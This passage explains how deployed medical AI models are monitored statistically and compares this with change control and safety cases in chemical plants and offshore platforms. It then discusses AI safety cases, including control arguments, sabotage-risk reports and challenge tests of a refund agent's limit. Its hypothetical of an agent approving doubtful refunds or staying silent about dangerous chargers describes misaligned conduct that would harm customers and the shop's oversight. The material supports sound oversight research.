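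A hospital could also narrow the limits to two standard deviations. The Shewhart chart with 100 cases would then detect the change in 3.6 weeks on average, but it would give a false alarm every 35 weeks. Even with the wider limits, a hospital that ran 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm every 4.5 years, would get one about every 12 weeks. Each false alarm would take up staff time, and people who have investigated several may be slower to look into a real alarm.

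### Looking as often as one likes

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If a hospital ran one every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year even if the model never changed. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests, which remain reliable however often someone checks the data and whenever they decide to stop.

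These tests work like a bet. A statistician starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is still 5%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968. If the error rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. In general, for a stake E and any chosen level α,

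P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The statistician can therefore check the stake after every patient and raise the alarm when it reaches 20. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the stake takes about 400 cases on average to reach that level.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies such a test to data from a trial described in 1965, with 100 patients in each group. Seven percent of patients died in one group and 1% in another. The stake grew to about 15, well short of the 40 required at the chosen significance level.

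A plain bet is also poorly suited to a model that works well for a long time and then deteriorates, because the stake shrinks while the model works well. After a good year with 100 cases a week, the stake would take about 45 weeks at the higher error rate to get back to 1. The cumulative sum avoids this by never falling below zero, which amounts to restarting the bet. However, it lacks the lifetime guarantee and will eventually give a false alarm.

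*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts of this kind to monitor credit-risk models like the one in the lender example. Its test takes the number of defaults in each month as given and checks which borrowers defaulted. It should therefore raise an alarm if the model gets worse at ranking borrowers, but not if a recession raises every borrower's odds of default by the same factor.

Another family of methods, conformal test martingales, tests whether new cases still appear to come from the same source as the old ones. *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version for AI systems in use. In the simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), the standard version reliably caught only sharp changes. It was much weaker when the data drifted slowly, and the evidence of a shift could even fade as the changed data became the "new normal".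 It also gave no easily interpreted measure of whether a change was harmful. Patients and practices in hospitals often change gradually, so even a statistically valid test may not be useful there.

### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

A hospital may notice that its patients are getting older long before it knows whether its model is making more mistakes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that whether the patients have changed and whether the model has become less accurate are separate questions that need separate tests.

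One test checks whether the data have changed since before deployment. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the right answer does not, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. In label shift, a condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but patients who have it look the same as before. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer for them changes, for example because a new treatment has altered the usual outcome for such patients.

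The other test asks whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital will accept. If M₀ is the model's accuracy before deployment, M₁ its accuracy now and τ the largest tolerable drop, the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ.

In the full procedure, a hospital tests for changes in the data, then tests whether any change has hurt performance, and then looks for the affected patients. It can collect more labels from those patients and recalibrate the model.

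Testing inputs requires no labels, so it can give an early warning. But concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged. Dolin and colleagues' test for it compares outcomes as well as inputs, and they list the scarcity of labels as an unsolved problem. A hospital that collected labels only after an alarm about inputs would miss this kind of drift. The hospital needs to keep labelling at least a small random sample of cases.

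Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues at the FDA and two universities tested how well control charts detect changed inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They considered a model designed for horizontal slices from a CT scan, which may fail on vertical ones. Their program turned each image into a list of numbers and measured how similar it was to a typical horizontal slice. They then simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. At most 1% of the images were vertical in the first month, and between 3% and 5% in the second. On the Shewhart chart, the daily average crossed the limit once, on day 37, and then returned to normal. The cumulative sum chart signalled two days after the change.

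The result depended heavily on how the program represented images. The version in the simulation, which had been trained on examples of both kinds of slice, caught 98% of the vertical ones, while a version without that training caught 1.4%. A hospital may not know in advance what the wrong images will look like. Zamzmi and colleagues also tried chest X-rays without giving the program any examples of what might go wrong, and it could still pick out other types of scan. But when they mixed children's X-rays in with adults', the cumulative sum detected the change and also gave several false alarms before the change happened.

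Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system raised an alarm about a shift in one input, the latest result of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The team then ran the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the shift. They concluded that a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the final score, which suggests that this one did little damage. The alarm had detected a real change in the data, but it did not show that the predictions had become worse.

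### An alarm during the pandemic

Monitoring outcomes gives more direct evidence, but takes longer. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA used 2,434 UCSF records to reconstruct how monitoring would have gone. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict which patients would feel sick after surgery, then left it unchanged. They used data from the next 200 patients to set up a cumulative sum chart, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019.

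The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. In hindsight, the sum had started to climb in May, so the alarm came months after the apparent change. The team offered several possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not distinguish between them. The team had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm is weaker evidence than one from a stricter chart would be, although the timing makes a real change plausible.

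They also tried retraining the model after every ten new records, and found no further change in how well its predicted risks matched the outcomes. This comparison is biased in favour of retraining, because monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, when the disruption was already under way. The retrained model was also not very good at telling patients apart. Given one patient who would feel sick and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who would 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

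Constant retraining is the main alternative to monitoring a fixed model. Dolin and colleagues object that it needs a steady supply of labels and can adjust the model to random fluctuations. It also makes inspection harder, because the model that made a bad decision may no longer exist when inspectors come to examine it. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that retraining delayed alarms, sometimes because it had repaired the model before the chart could detect a problem. A hospital can both retrain and monitor a model, as long as it keeps the cases it uses for each separate.

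None of these studies measured whether monitoring the model left patients better off. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulated data or records from a single private source.

### Who does the monitoring

Estimates of how often AI models deteriorate need careful interpretation. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies as indicating that more than 90% of AI models can get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses one such figure, from an analysis of 128 model-dataset pairs in several fields. Performance fell in 91% of the pairs, but this does not mean that 91% of the tools in pathology laboratories will deteriorate. The article also recommends that laboratories set a warning threshold and a stop threshold, and suspend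 a tool when safety is at risk.

In a national sample of US hospitals in 2024, 58.1% monitored AI tools after introducing them, and most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

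The same framework article gives an example of why control limits matter. A model for diagnosing COVID-19 scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks on the ranking measure described above, with values ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. The low of 0.66 could be a real decline or ordinary variation, depending on how many patients each value was based on. Without control limits, a manager could interpret it either way.

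Some newer systems have built-in record-keeping. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that first runs each model in "silent mode", before clinicians see its results. After that, the platform logs every input, output and model version, and how clinicians used the result. It also reports performance by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. These logs provide much of the data a control chart needs, but someone still has to determine the correct answers and respond to the alarms.

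Feng and colleagues proposed that hospitals create dedicated units of clinicians, statisticians and computer staff for this work. They warned that a vendor who monitors its own product has a conflict of interest, though it can also learn from many hospitals at once. They expected hospitals and vendors to share the work but wanted an independent body to run the monitoring itself. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* draws on interviews with people who work with medical AI, and uses “responsibility vacuum” to describe what happens when nobody takes the job on.

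### Identical copies and different hospitals

An inspector at a flour mill learns more from weighing 50 bags than five because every bag is different. Copies of a software version are identical, so two copies of a typical diagnostic model return the same answer for the same scan, and an inspector learns nothing by testing the second. The variation comes from what people put into the software and what they do with the answer, so an inspector has to sample scanners, patients, wards and working habits.

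Ten hospitals using the same version could pool 40 labelled cases each to get the 400-case chart from the worked example. If an update introduced a fault everywhere, they would find it much sooner than any of them could alone. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses simulation to study the feasibility of a shared monitoring service. But pooling hides local problems. If a new scanner raised the error rate from 5% to 8% at one of the ten hospitals, the pooled rate would be only 5.3%, and the chart would be very unlikely to signal soon.

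Factories also have more control over their measurements. Feng and colleagues point out that industrial data are much more uniform than medical data, and that manufacturers can decide how to collect them. A mill can weigh any bag immediately, using the same scale each time.

### Right answers that come late or never

A model that predicts whether a patient will survive for 30 days cannot get its first label for 30 days. In the worked example, that delay would lengthen the average wait for an alarm from 2.6 weeks to almost seven. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting drift, concludes that performance-based methods suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring because they depend on labels. Feng and colleagues suggest using a substitute outcome, such as survival for five days. This would allow an earlier alarm but could miss a change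 that affects only later deaths.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* reports that doctors in radiology often resist checking AI results as they work. The radiologist's final report can serve as the correct answer instead, and the study uses language models to read these reports. This greatly reduces the work of labelling, but the language model's mistakes end up on the chart. Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no diagnoses is wrong in 5% of cases, and the language model independently misreads 4% of the reports. The two will disagree in 8.6% of cases. The chart can still work with 8.6% as its baseline, as long as the misreading rate stays the same. If an update makes the language model worse, the chart may signal a fault in a diagnostic model that has not changed.

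The supply of labels can also stop. Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which would remove the reports that hospitals use for checking. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. That would restore an unbiased sample, but serious misses should be rare, so a control chart would be slow to detect an increase. Suppose the AI misses something in 0.5% of these X-rays and the rate doubles to 1%. If radiologists read 100 a week, a Shewhart chart would take almost 13 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and it would give a false alarm about every 71 weeks while the rate was still 0.5%.

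### When treatment changes the outcome

Unlike weighing a bag of flour, a medical prediction is supposed to change what happens next. Feng and colleagues observe that the more effective such a system is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 400 of them would return if nobody intervened. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for all 1,000, which prevents half of the returns. The records will show that 20% of the flagged patients came back instead of 40%, so the model appears to have become much less accurate. If the hospital later ran out of appointments, the model would appear to recover.

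One solution is to monitor only patients who received no extra treatment, as the nausea study did. Feng and colleagues proved that this can give valid results if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on information the monitoring takes into account, such as the model's prediction, or if the bias from their use of other information stays constant over time. Both conditions are hard to verify. The method also weakens as doctors come to trust the model. In a simulation where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, very few high-risk patients remained untreated, and a change that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect.

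Hospitals could instead withhold the model's prediction for a random selection of patients, or choose treatments partly at random. This gives cleaner evidence, but if the model is good, some patients lose its benefit. Ethics committees would have to decide how much of that loss is acceptable.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ways of monitoring a model for hospital readmissions in simulations where its performance suddenly fell. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected the fall fastest in some scenarios but was among the slowest in others. Where it was fastest, this was partly because treatment had already made the model look bad before its performance fell. Randomising treatment sped up detection in some cases and slowed it in others, depending on which treatment group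 the change affected.

### Averages that hide a group

A model's overall error rate can stay steady while its error rate for one group of patients rises. Suppose 80% of a model's patients belong to group A and 20% to group B, and the error rate is 5% in both. If it falls to 4% in group A and rises to 9% in group B, the overall rate is still 5%. A chart of the overall rate will not detect this change, however many labels the hospital collects.

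Separate charts for each group would detect the rise, but each would have fewer cases. If the hospital labels 100 cases a week, only about 20 will come from group B. With three-standard-deviation limits, an alarm needs at least four errors among those 20. After group B's error rate rose to 9%, the first alarm would take about ten weeks on average. If the rate had not risen, a false alarm would occur about every 63 weeks. Charts for smaller groups, such as older women from one ward, would be slower still, and every extra chart would add false alarms.

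Feng and colleagues tested three standards for the readmission model. The loosest required good average performance, a stricter one required it in each of several groups chosen in advance, and the strictest required that the predicted risks not be overconfident for any kind of patient. Among the methods that allowed for the effect of treatment, those using the strictest standard consistently detected problems best. But an alarm under that standard is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in a very small group or the model may have been badly calibrated from the start.

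Dolin and colleagues propose a related test that compares where a model's mistakes fall before and after deployment, not just how many it makes. It could in principle detect the change in group B without anyone having specified that group beforehand. They leave identifying the affected patients as an open problem.

### Language models without an error rate

All these charts need a count of errors. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose auditing any AI system by statistically monitoring whether it stays within set limits, such as a maximum rate of unsafe behaviour. They acknowledge that these limits are often missing. Regulators have written some measurable standards for fairness, such as the four-fifths rule, but much research on AI safety proceeds as though people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it, without the measurable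 definition that a control chart needs.

Hospitals use language models as scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the record. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that there is no single correct paragraph to compare such a draft with. Clinicians have to judge against the evidence whether it is accurate, complete and safe, and they do not always agree. In one study the paper cites, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered.

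Since clinicians cannot read every note, developers use other language models as judges. A judge can produce an error rate for any number of notes, but the rate depends heavily on the judge. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Judges are also poor at noticing omissions. Across eight judge designs, they did barely better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. If a scribe stopped including advice to seek emergency care when chest pain returns, a chart of the judge's scores might stay flat.

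High overall agreement with clinicians is weak evidence that a judge catches unsafe notes. If five notes in a hundred are unsafe, a judge that passes all hundred agrees with clinicians 95% of the time but misses all five unsafe notes.

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians audit a random sample of notes and that hospitals chart a cumulative sum of how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. A rising sum could mean that the scribe, the judge, or the patients have changed. Having the judge rescore old notes would help show whether the judge is responsible.

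The chart would still depend on how many notes clinicians read. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. If clinicians audited 100 of those notes each week and their rate of disagreement with the judge rose from 5% to 8%, the cumulative sum in the worked example would signal after five and a half weeks on average. By then the system would have drafted more than five million notes.

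## Chemical plants: safety cases and review of every change

A control chart detects a change only after it has started to do harm, which is too late for a chemical plant, where one bad modification can cause an explosion. Regulators of chemical plants and oil platforms therefore require companies to look for hazards in advance. Under change control, a company must review a modification for new hazards before making it. A safety case is the company's written argument, supported by evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

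### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England. It killed 28 workers and damaged almost 2,000 buildings in the area. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* that more would have died on a weekday, when people worked in the main office block.

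The plant heated cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used to make nylon, to 155 °C under pressure in a row of six linked reactors. In late March workers found a two-metre crack in the fifth. Managers decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports that staff drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, made it in about 30 hours and rested it on scaffolding. The plant was running again four days after the decision.

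The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe was bent, with flexible bellows at either end. Nobody worked out what the pressure inside would do to a bent pipe. Later calculations indicated that the bellows would probably fail at about 10.3 bar. The plant's relief valve, meant to release dangerous pressure, opened at 11 bar, too late to protect the new pipe. Staff had tested the pipe for leaks with gas at 9 bar, but the British Standard called for a test with liquid at 14.3 bar.

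The pipe held for two months. During a difficult start-up on 1 June the pressure rose higher than before, the pipe gave way, and at least ten tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and caught fire. *The Flixborough Disaster*, the Court of Inquiry's official report, describes the plant as well designed and well built, and blames "a modification which destroyed its integrity". An industrial chemist later suggested that water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden jump in pressure. HSE's experiments confirmed that this could happen, but a sound plant would probably have survived the jump.

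### Reviewing a change before it takes effect

The Court of Inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. After any significant modification to a pressurised system containing hazardous materials, a competent person should inspect and test the system before the plant restarts.

That rule would have caught the pipe, which everyone knew was a modification. Flixborough had also gone through several changes that were harder to recognise. In late 1973 the plant switched off the reactors' stirrers to save electricity, and water may have collected as a result. Workers sprayed cooling water on the fifth reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water cracked the steel. Then the works engineer left, and an electrical engineer without the necessary training took over coordinating maintenance. None of the remaining senior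 staff could see that the pipe posed an engineering problem.

In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a companion article to Turney's, Mundy argues that companies still treat change control as a matter for engineers and neglect changes that begin outside engineering. He also thinks a review of the cooling water might not have revealed the danger. Finding it might have required a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes.

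In the modern process that Mundy describes, whoever proposes a change writes down what it involves and marks it on the plant's drawings. Specialists from several fields look for hazards, and a database blocks the next step until people with the right competence have signed. A temporary change gets an expiry date so that it does not become permanent by neglect. An emergency route lets urgent changes go ahead after a shorter review, with a fuller one to follow as soon as possible. Mundy warns that if the process is too slow, people may bypass it, and safety improvements are delayed along with other changes.

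### The American rule

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires change control at plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The purpose of its process safety management rule is "preventing or minimizing the consequences of chemical accidents" (OSHA, 1992). The rule applies, for example, to any process with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine or, with some exceptions, 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), the current text of the rule, requires several kinds of check.

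| Check | When the company must do it |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | At the outset, with an update at least every five years |
| Change review | Before any change except a "replacement in kind" |
| Pre-startup review | Before dangerous chemicals enter a new plant or a significantly modified one |
| Certification that operating procedures are up to date | Every year |
| Compliance audit | At least every three years |
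| Incident investigation | Starting within 48 hours of an accident or near miss that could have been catastrophic |

In the hazard analysis, a team that includes someone with experience of the process identifies what could go wrong and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The change review then covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The pre-startup review confirms that the construction matches the design specifications, procedures are in place, and operators are trained.

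A company can replace a part without a review if the new part, such as a valve, meets the same design specification as the old one. This exemption for "replacements in kind" keeps the number of reviews manageable. The Flixborough pipe would not have qualified because it had no specification to meet.

The five-year update exists partly to catch changes that nobody reported. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the hazard analysis still matches the plant. A team that walked through Nypro's reactor hall with the original analysis would have noticed that the stirrers were off, even if no one had filed a form about the change.

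The company carries out all of these checks itself. The three-year audit must include at least one person who knows the process, but that person may be an employee. OSHA's inspectors can visit and ask for the records, but much of what they inspect is the company's own inspection work.

### The safety case after Piper Alpha

Britain regulated offshore platforms more strictly after an accident on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 workers there removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas liquids leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. The accident was worse because the owners had built the platform to produce oil and later added gas processing, without firewalls that could withstand an explosion.

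A government inspector had visited the Piper Alpha oil platform the month before it exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that operators present a safety case for every installation, and that the Health and Safety Executive take over safety regulation from the energy department, which had also promoted oil production.

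In a safety case, the operator of an offshore platform identifies the accidents that could kill many people on it, describes the measures against each one, and argues that these reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted the case. HSE's specialists look for missing hazards and weak evidence, and its inspectors then go offshore to check that the operator does what the case describes. If the case relies on fire pumps that start within a certain time, an inspector can ask someone to start them.

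The operator must keep the safety case current. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the "current safety case" is the one the authorities have accepted, plus any revisions that may take effect without their acceptance. The authorities must accept material changes before they take effect, and the operator must review the whole case at least every five years.

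This arrangement suits an industry where every platform is different. A regulator who wrote detailed rules for all of them could never keep the rules up to date, and an operator could follow every rule and still miss a hazard specific to its own platform. The disadvantage is that the operator writes the argument and knows far more than the official who reads it.

### When the argument becomes paperwork

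In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as a document to finish and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

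*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) relates this to a wider criticism by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. Safety arguments often leave out important considerations, and assessors may miss an omitted hazard even if they check every step of the argument. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to how a system might fail.

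Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer argue that the system is safe and an independent group argue that it is not. The regulator then decides after hearing both sides, as in a trial. This should expose more gaps than a single document would, provided that the independent group has expertise and access comparable to the developer's. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for such groups. Offshore inspection also guards against empty paperwork, because an inspector who asks for the fire pumps to be started does not have to rely on how well the document is written.

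### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit. Misled by faulty instruments, they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which poured out of a vent stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors working in temporary trailers near the unit. The refinery had begun a change review for the largest trailer, but people moved in before the review was complete.

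A year earlier the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. BP's managers took such figures as evidence of safety, and a panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that this was a serious mistake. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and sprains. A refinery can reduce them with handrails and gloves while its alarms stop working and its pipes corrode. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, OSHA also relied on injury rates and concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high, so a refinery with few injuries received less attention.

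Flixborough had shown the same pattern. The Court of Inquiry called Nypro "very safety conscious" and praised its safety manager, who had a proper system for everyday hazards.

The Baker Panel wanted BP to measure safety better, using both lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already happened, such as injuries or chemical leaks. A leading indicator, such as the share of alarms that fail a test, measures the condition of the safeguards before anything happens. Mundy's examples from change control are the number of temporary changes past their expiry date and the number of permanent changes with paperwork still unfinished after six months. At Texas City, a count of trailers occupied before their review was finished would have been a leading indicator.

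Managers can also misread or manipulate leading indicators. The number of overdue change reviews falls when staff finish the reviews, but it also falls when they sign forms without reading them or stop reporting changes.

### Whether the rules reduced accidents

Turney writes that there is "no doubt" the process industry is much safer than it was fifty years ago, but he gives no figures. Better materials, instruments and training would have helped even without new rules. HSE's *Safety cases* states that the offshore regulations aim to reduce major accident risks, which is not evidence that they have done so.

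The question is hard to answer because disasters are rare. Piper Alpha was the only fire or explosion on its scale in Britain's first two decades or so of offshore production, and there has been none in the 38 years since. If the true rate had stayed at one every 20 years, the chance of going 38 years without one would be e^−1.9, or about 15%. The record is encouraging, but luck could explain it.

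The Texas City explosion came 13 years after the US process safety rule took effect. OSHA afterwards cited BP for about 300 violations and fined it $21 million. One accident cannot show that the rule has no benefit, but this one shows that a company can be subject to all these checks for years while its plant deteriorates, and that the regulator may find out only afterwards. Leaks and failed safeguards are much more frequent than disasters, so counting them would be a better test of the rules. A convincing study would compare these counts at similar plants with and without the rules, and allow for the better reporting that the rules bring.

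### Safety cases for AI

Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers write safety cases before deploying advanced models. The developer would define the whole system, including the people and software that monitor the model, and list the outcomes that must not happen. It would then argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

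They described four kinds of argument for this:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it could not do so given the restrictions around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe.

Inability is the easiest argument to make when a model is weak. Suppose the fear is that terrorists will use the model to develop a biological weapon. Testers list the ways it could help and design harmless tasks that need the same knowledge. They train the model on examples of those tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. If it still fails by a wide margin, it probably cannot help much with the weapon either. The argument also holds only if the model remains incapable after deployment, when users may give it new tools and better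 instructions.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to become unable to make this argument as models improved and to rely on control instead. That soon happened. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and released it with stronger safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework, under which models that reach certain levels of dangerous ability need a safety case review before release. Anthropic also published a report in 2025 arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. An outside evaluator reviewed that report, and Anthropic issued similar reports on newer models in 2026.

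These arguments have weaker foundations than those for a platform, where an engineer can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well when extra training reliably reveals a model's abilities, and that testers will inevitably miss some ways to misuse it. They recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certification if it does not.

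### A system can be unsafe without a faulty part

Safety cases for AI tend to concentrate on the model. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Leveson's work to argue that this is too narrow, because safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the organisation that runs it. In his example, developers of crime-prediction software can adjust the model until its predictions meet a standard of fairness. But if the police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the next round of data will carry that bias back into the model.

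Software that reliably does what its developers specified can still be dangerous if they specified the wrong thing. Leveson found that nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. She also described a "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what an engineer can add to a machine, but no comparable limit stops a programmer from adding another function, so software grows until nobody fully understands it. Dobbe considers large language models an extreme case of this problem.

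He also draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's observation that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Each step, such as switching off the stirrers, looks reasonable at the time. Because the drift is predictable, an organisation can watch for it with leading indicators. For an AI system, these might include how many changes went live before their review was finished, or how many planted mistakes the human reviewers missed. Complaint counts, like injury rates, are lagging indicators and can stay low while the safeguards weaken.

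### How often to check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check each part of an AI company as often as that part changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough assessment once or twice a year would be enough. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

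Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. After a material change, the auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had completed a review. Similarly, an aviation company that no longer meets the terms of its approval has to apply for an amendment.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus. The chemical industry can exempt replacements in kind from review because the specification of a part, such as a valve, covers nearly everything that matters about it. A language model has no such specification, so nobody can inspect a new version and confirm that it is equivalent to the old one. Medical regulators partly solve this problem by approving certain changes in advance.

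*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) separates four activities that people often group together as continuous assurance. Its worked example is an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds up to a limit, which a separate program on the company's server enforces. The table lists the four activities beside their counterparts in a chemical plant.

| Activity | Chemical plant | Refund agent | What it establishes |
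|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Five-year update of the hazard analysis | Renewal of permission to operate, every 90 days for the riskiest systems | Whether the evidence is still current |
| Continuous monitoring | Pressure and temperature alarms | Daily count of attempted and completed refunds above the limit | Whether a measurement has crossed a threshold |
| Scheduled challenge | Test of an emergency valve | Forced attempts to get a refund above the limit | Whether a safeguard works when something goes wrong |
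| Event-triggered reassessment | Review of a new pipe | Retest after a change of model, instructions or tools | Whether earlier evidence survives the change |

Monitoring and challenge are easy to confuse. If the agent completes no excessive refunds in a month, the limit may be working, or perhaps nobody tried to get around it. Only a deliberate attempt can show which is true. Texas City's instruments were monitoring the tower, but they were faulty, and a challenge would have revealed this.

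Srivastava would also list the components that each piece of evidence depends on, and how heavily. A major update to the model would invalidate evidence that depends critically on the model. Evidence that depends on it less would need a retest or a review, and evidence that does not depend on it would remain valid, so the company would not have to repeat every test after every change. He describes the scheme as a proposal that nobody has validated, and all the numbers in his example are invented.

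### A new instruction and a new tool

Suppose a shop runs such an agent with a refund limit of £100. Its manager adds the sentence "Resolve complaints without involving staff where possible" to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

Most of OSHA's questions about a change are easy to answer here. The change is meant to shorten queues, it is permanent, the head of customer service can authorise it, and staff should expect fewer referrals. Its effect on safety is much harder to determine. The agent might approve more doubtful refunds just under £100. It might also refund a customer whose phone charger had started to smoke without telling anyone that the shop is selling dangerous chargers.

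In some ways the shop is far better placed than Nypro, which had only a chalk drawing of its pipe and could not test the pipe on a small share of the cyclohexane first. The shop's software can record exactly which words changed, when, and who authorized the change. It can run the old and new instructions on thousands of past conversations overnight and compare the results. It can also try the new version on 1% of customers and restore the old one within seconds.

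But a mechanical engineer could have calculated from that drawing that the pipe was unsafe, and the company failed to ask one. No expert can work out from the new sentence what the agent will do with a smoking charger, so the shop has to test the agent, and the results are only statistical. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 299 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. The trials must also resemble what customers will really write, and the shop must have thought to include chargers.

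The size of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. In Srivastava's example, a small change to the system prompt leaves all existing evidence valid. This is reasonable for evidence about the refund limit, which the server enforces whatever the model does, but a mistake for evidence about how the agent handles dangerous products, where one short sentence could matter more than a page of others. Small changes also add up. If the shop edits the instructions every week, it will make about 13 edits between 90-day reviews and 260 in the five years that OSHA allows between hazard analyses. Srivastava advises companies to limit how many small changes they make before a fresh review, but he does not work out what the limit should be.

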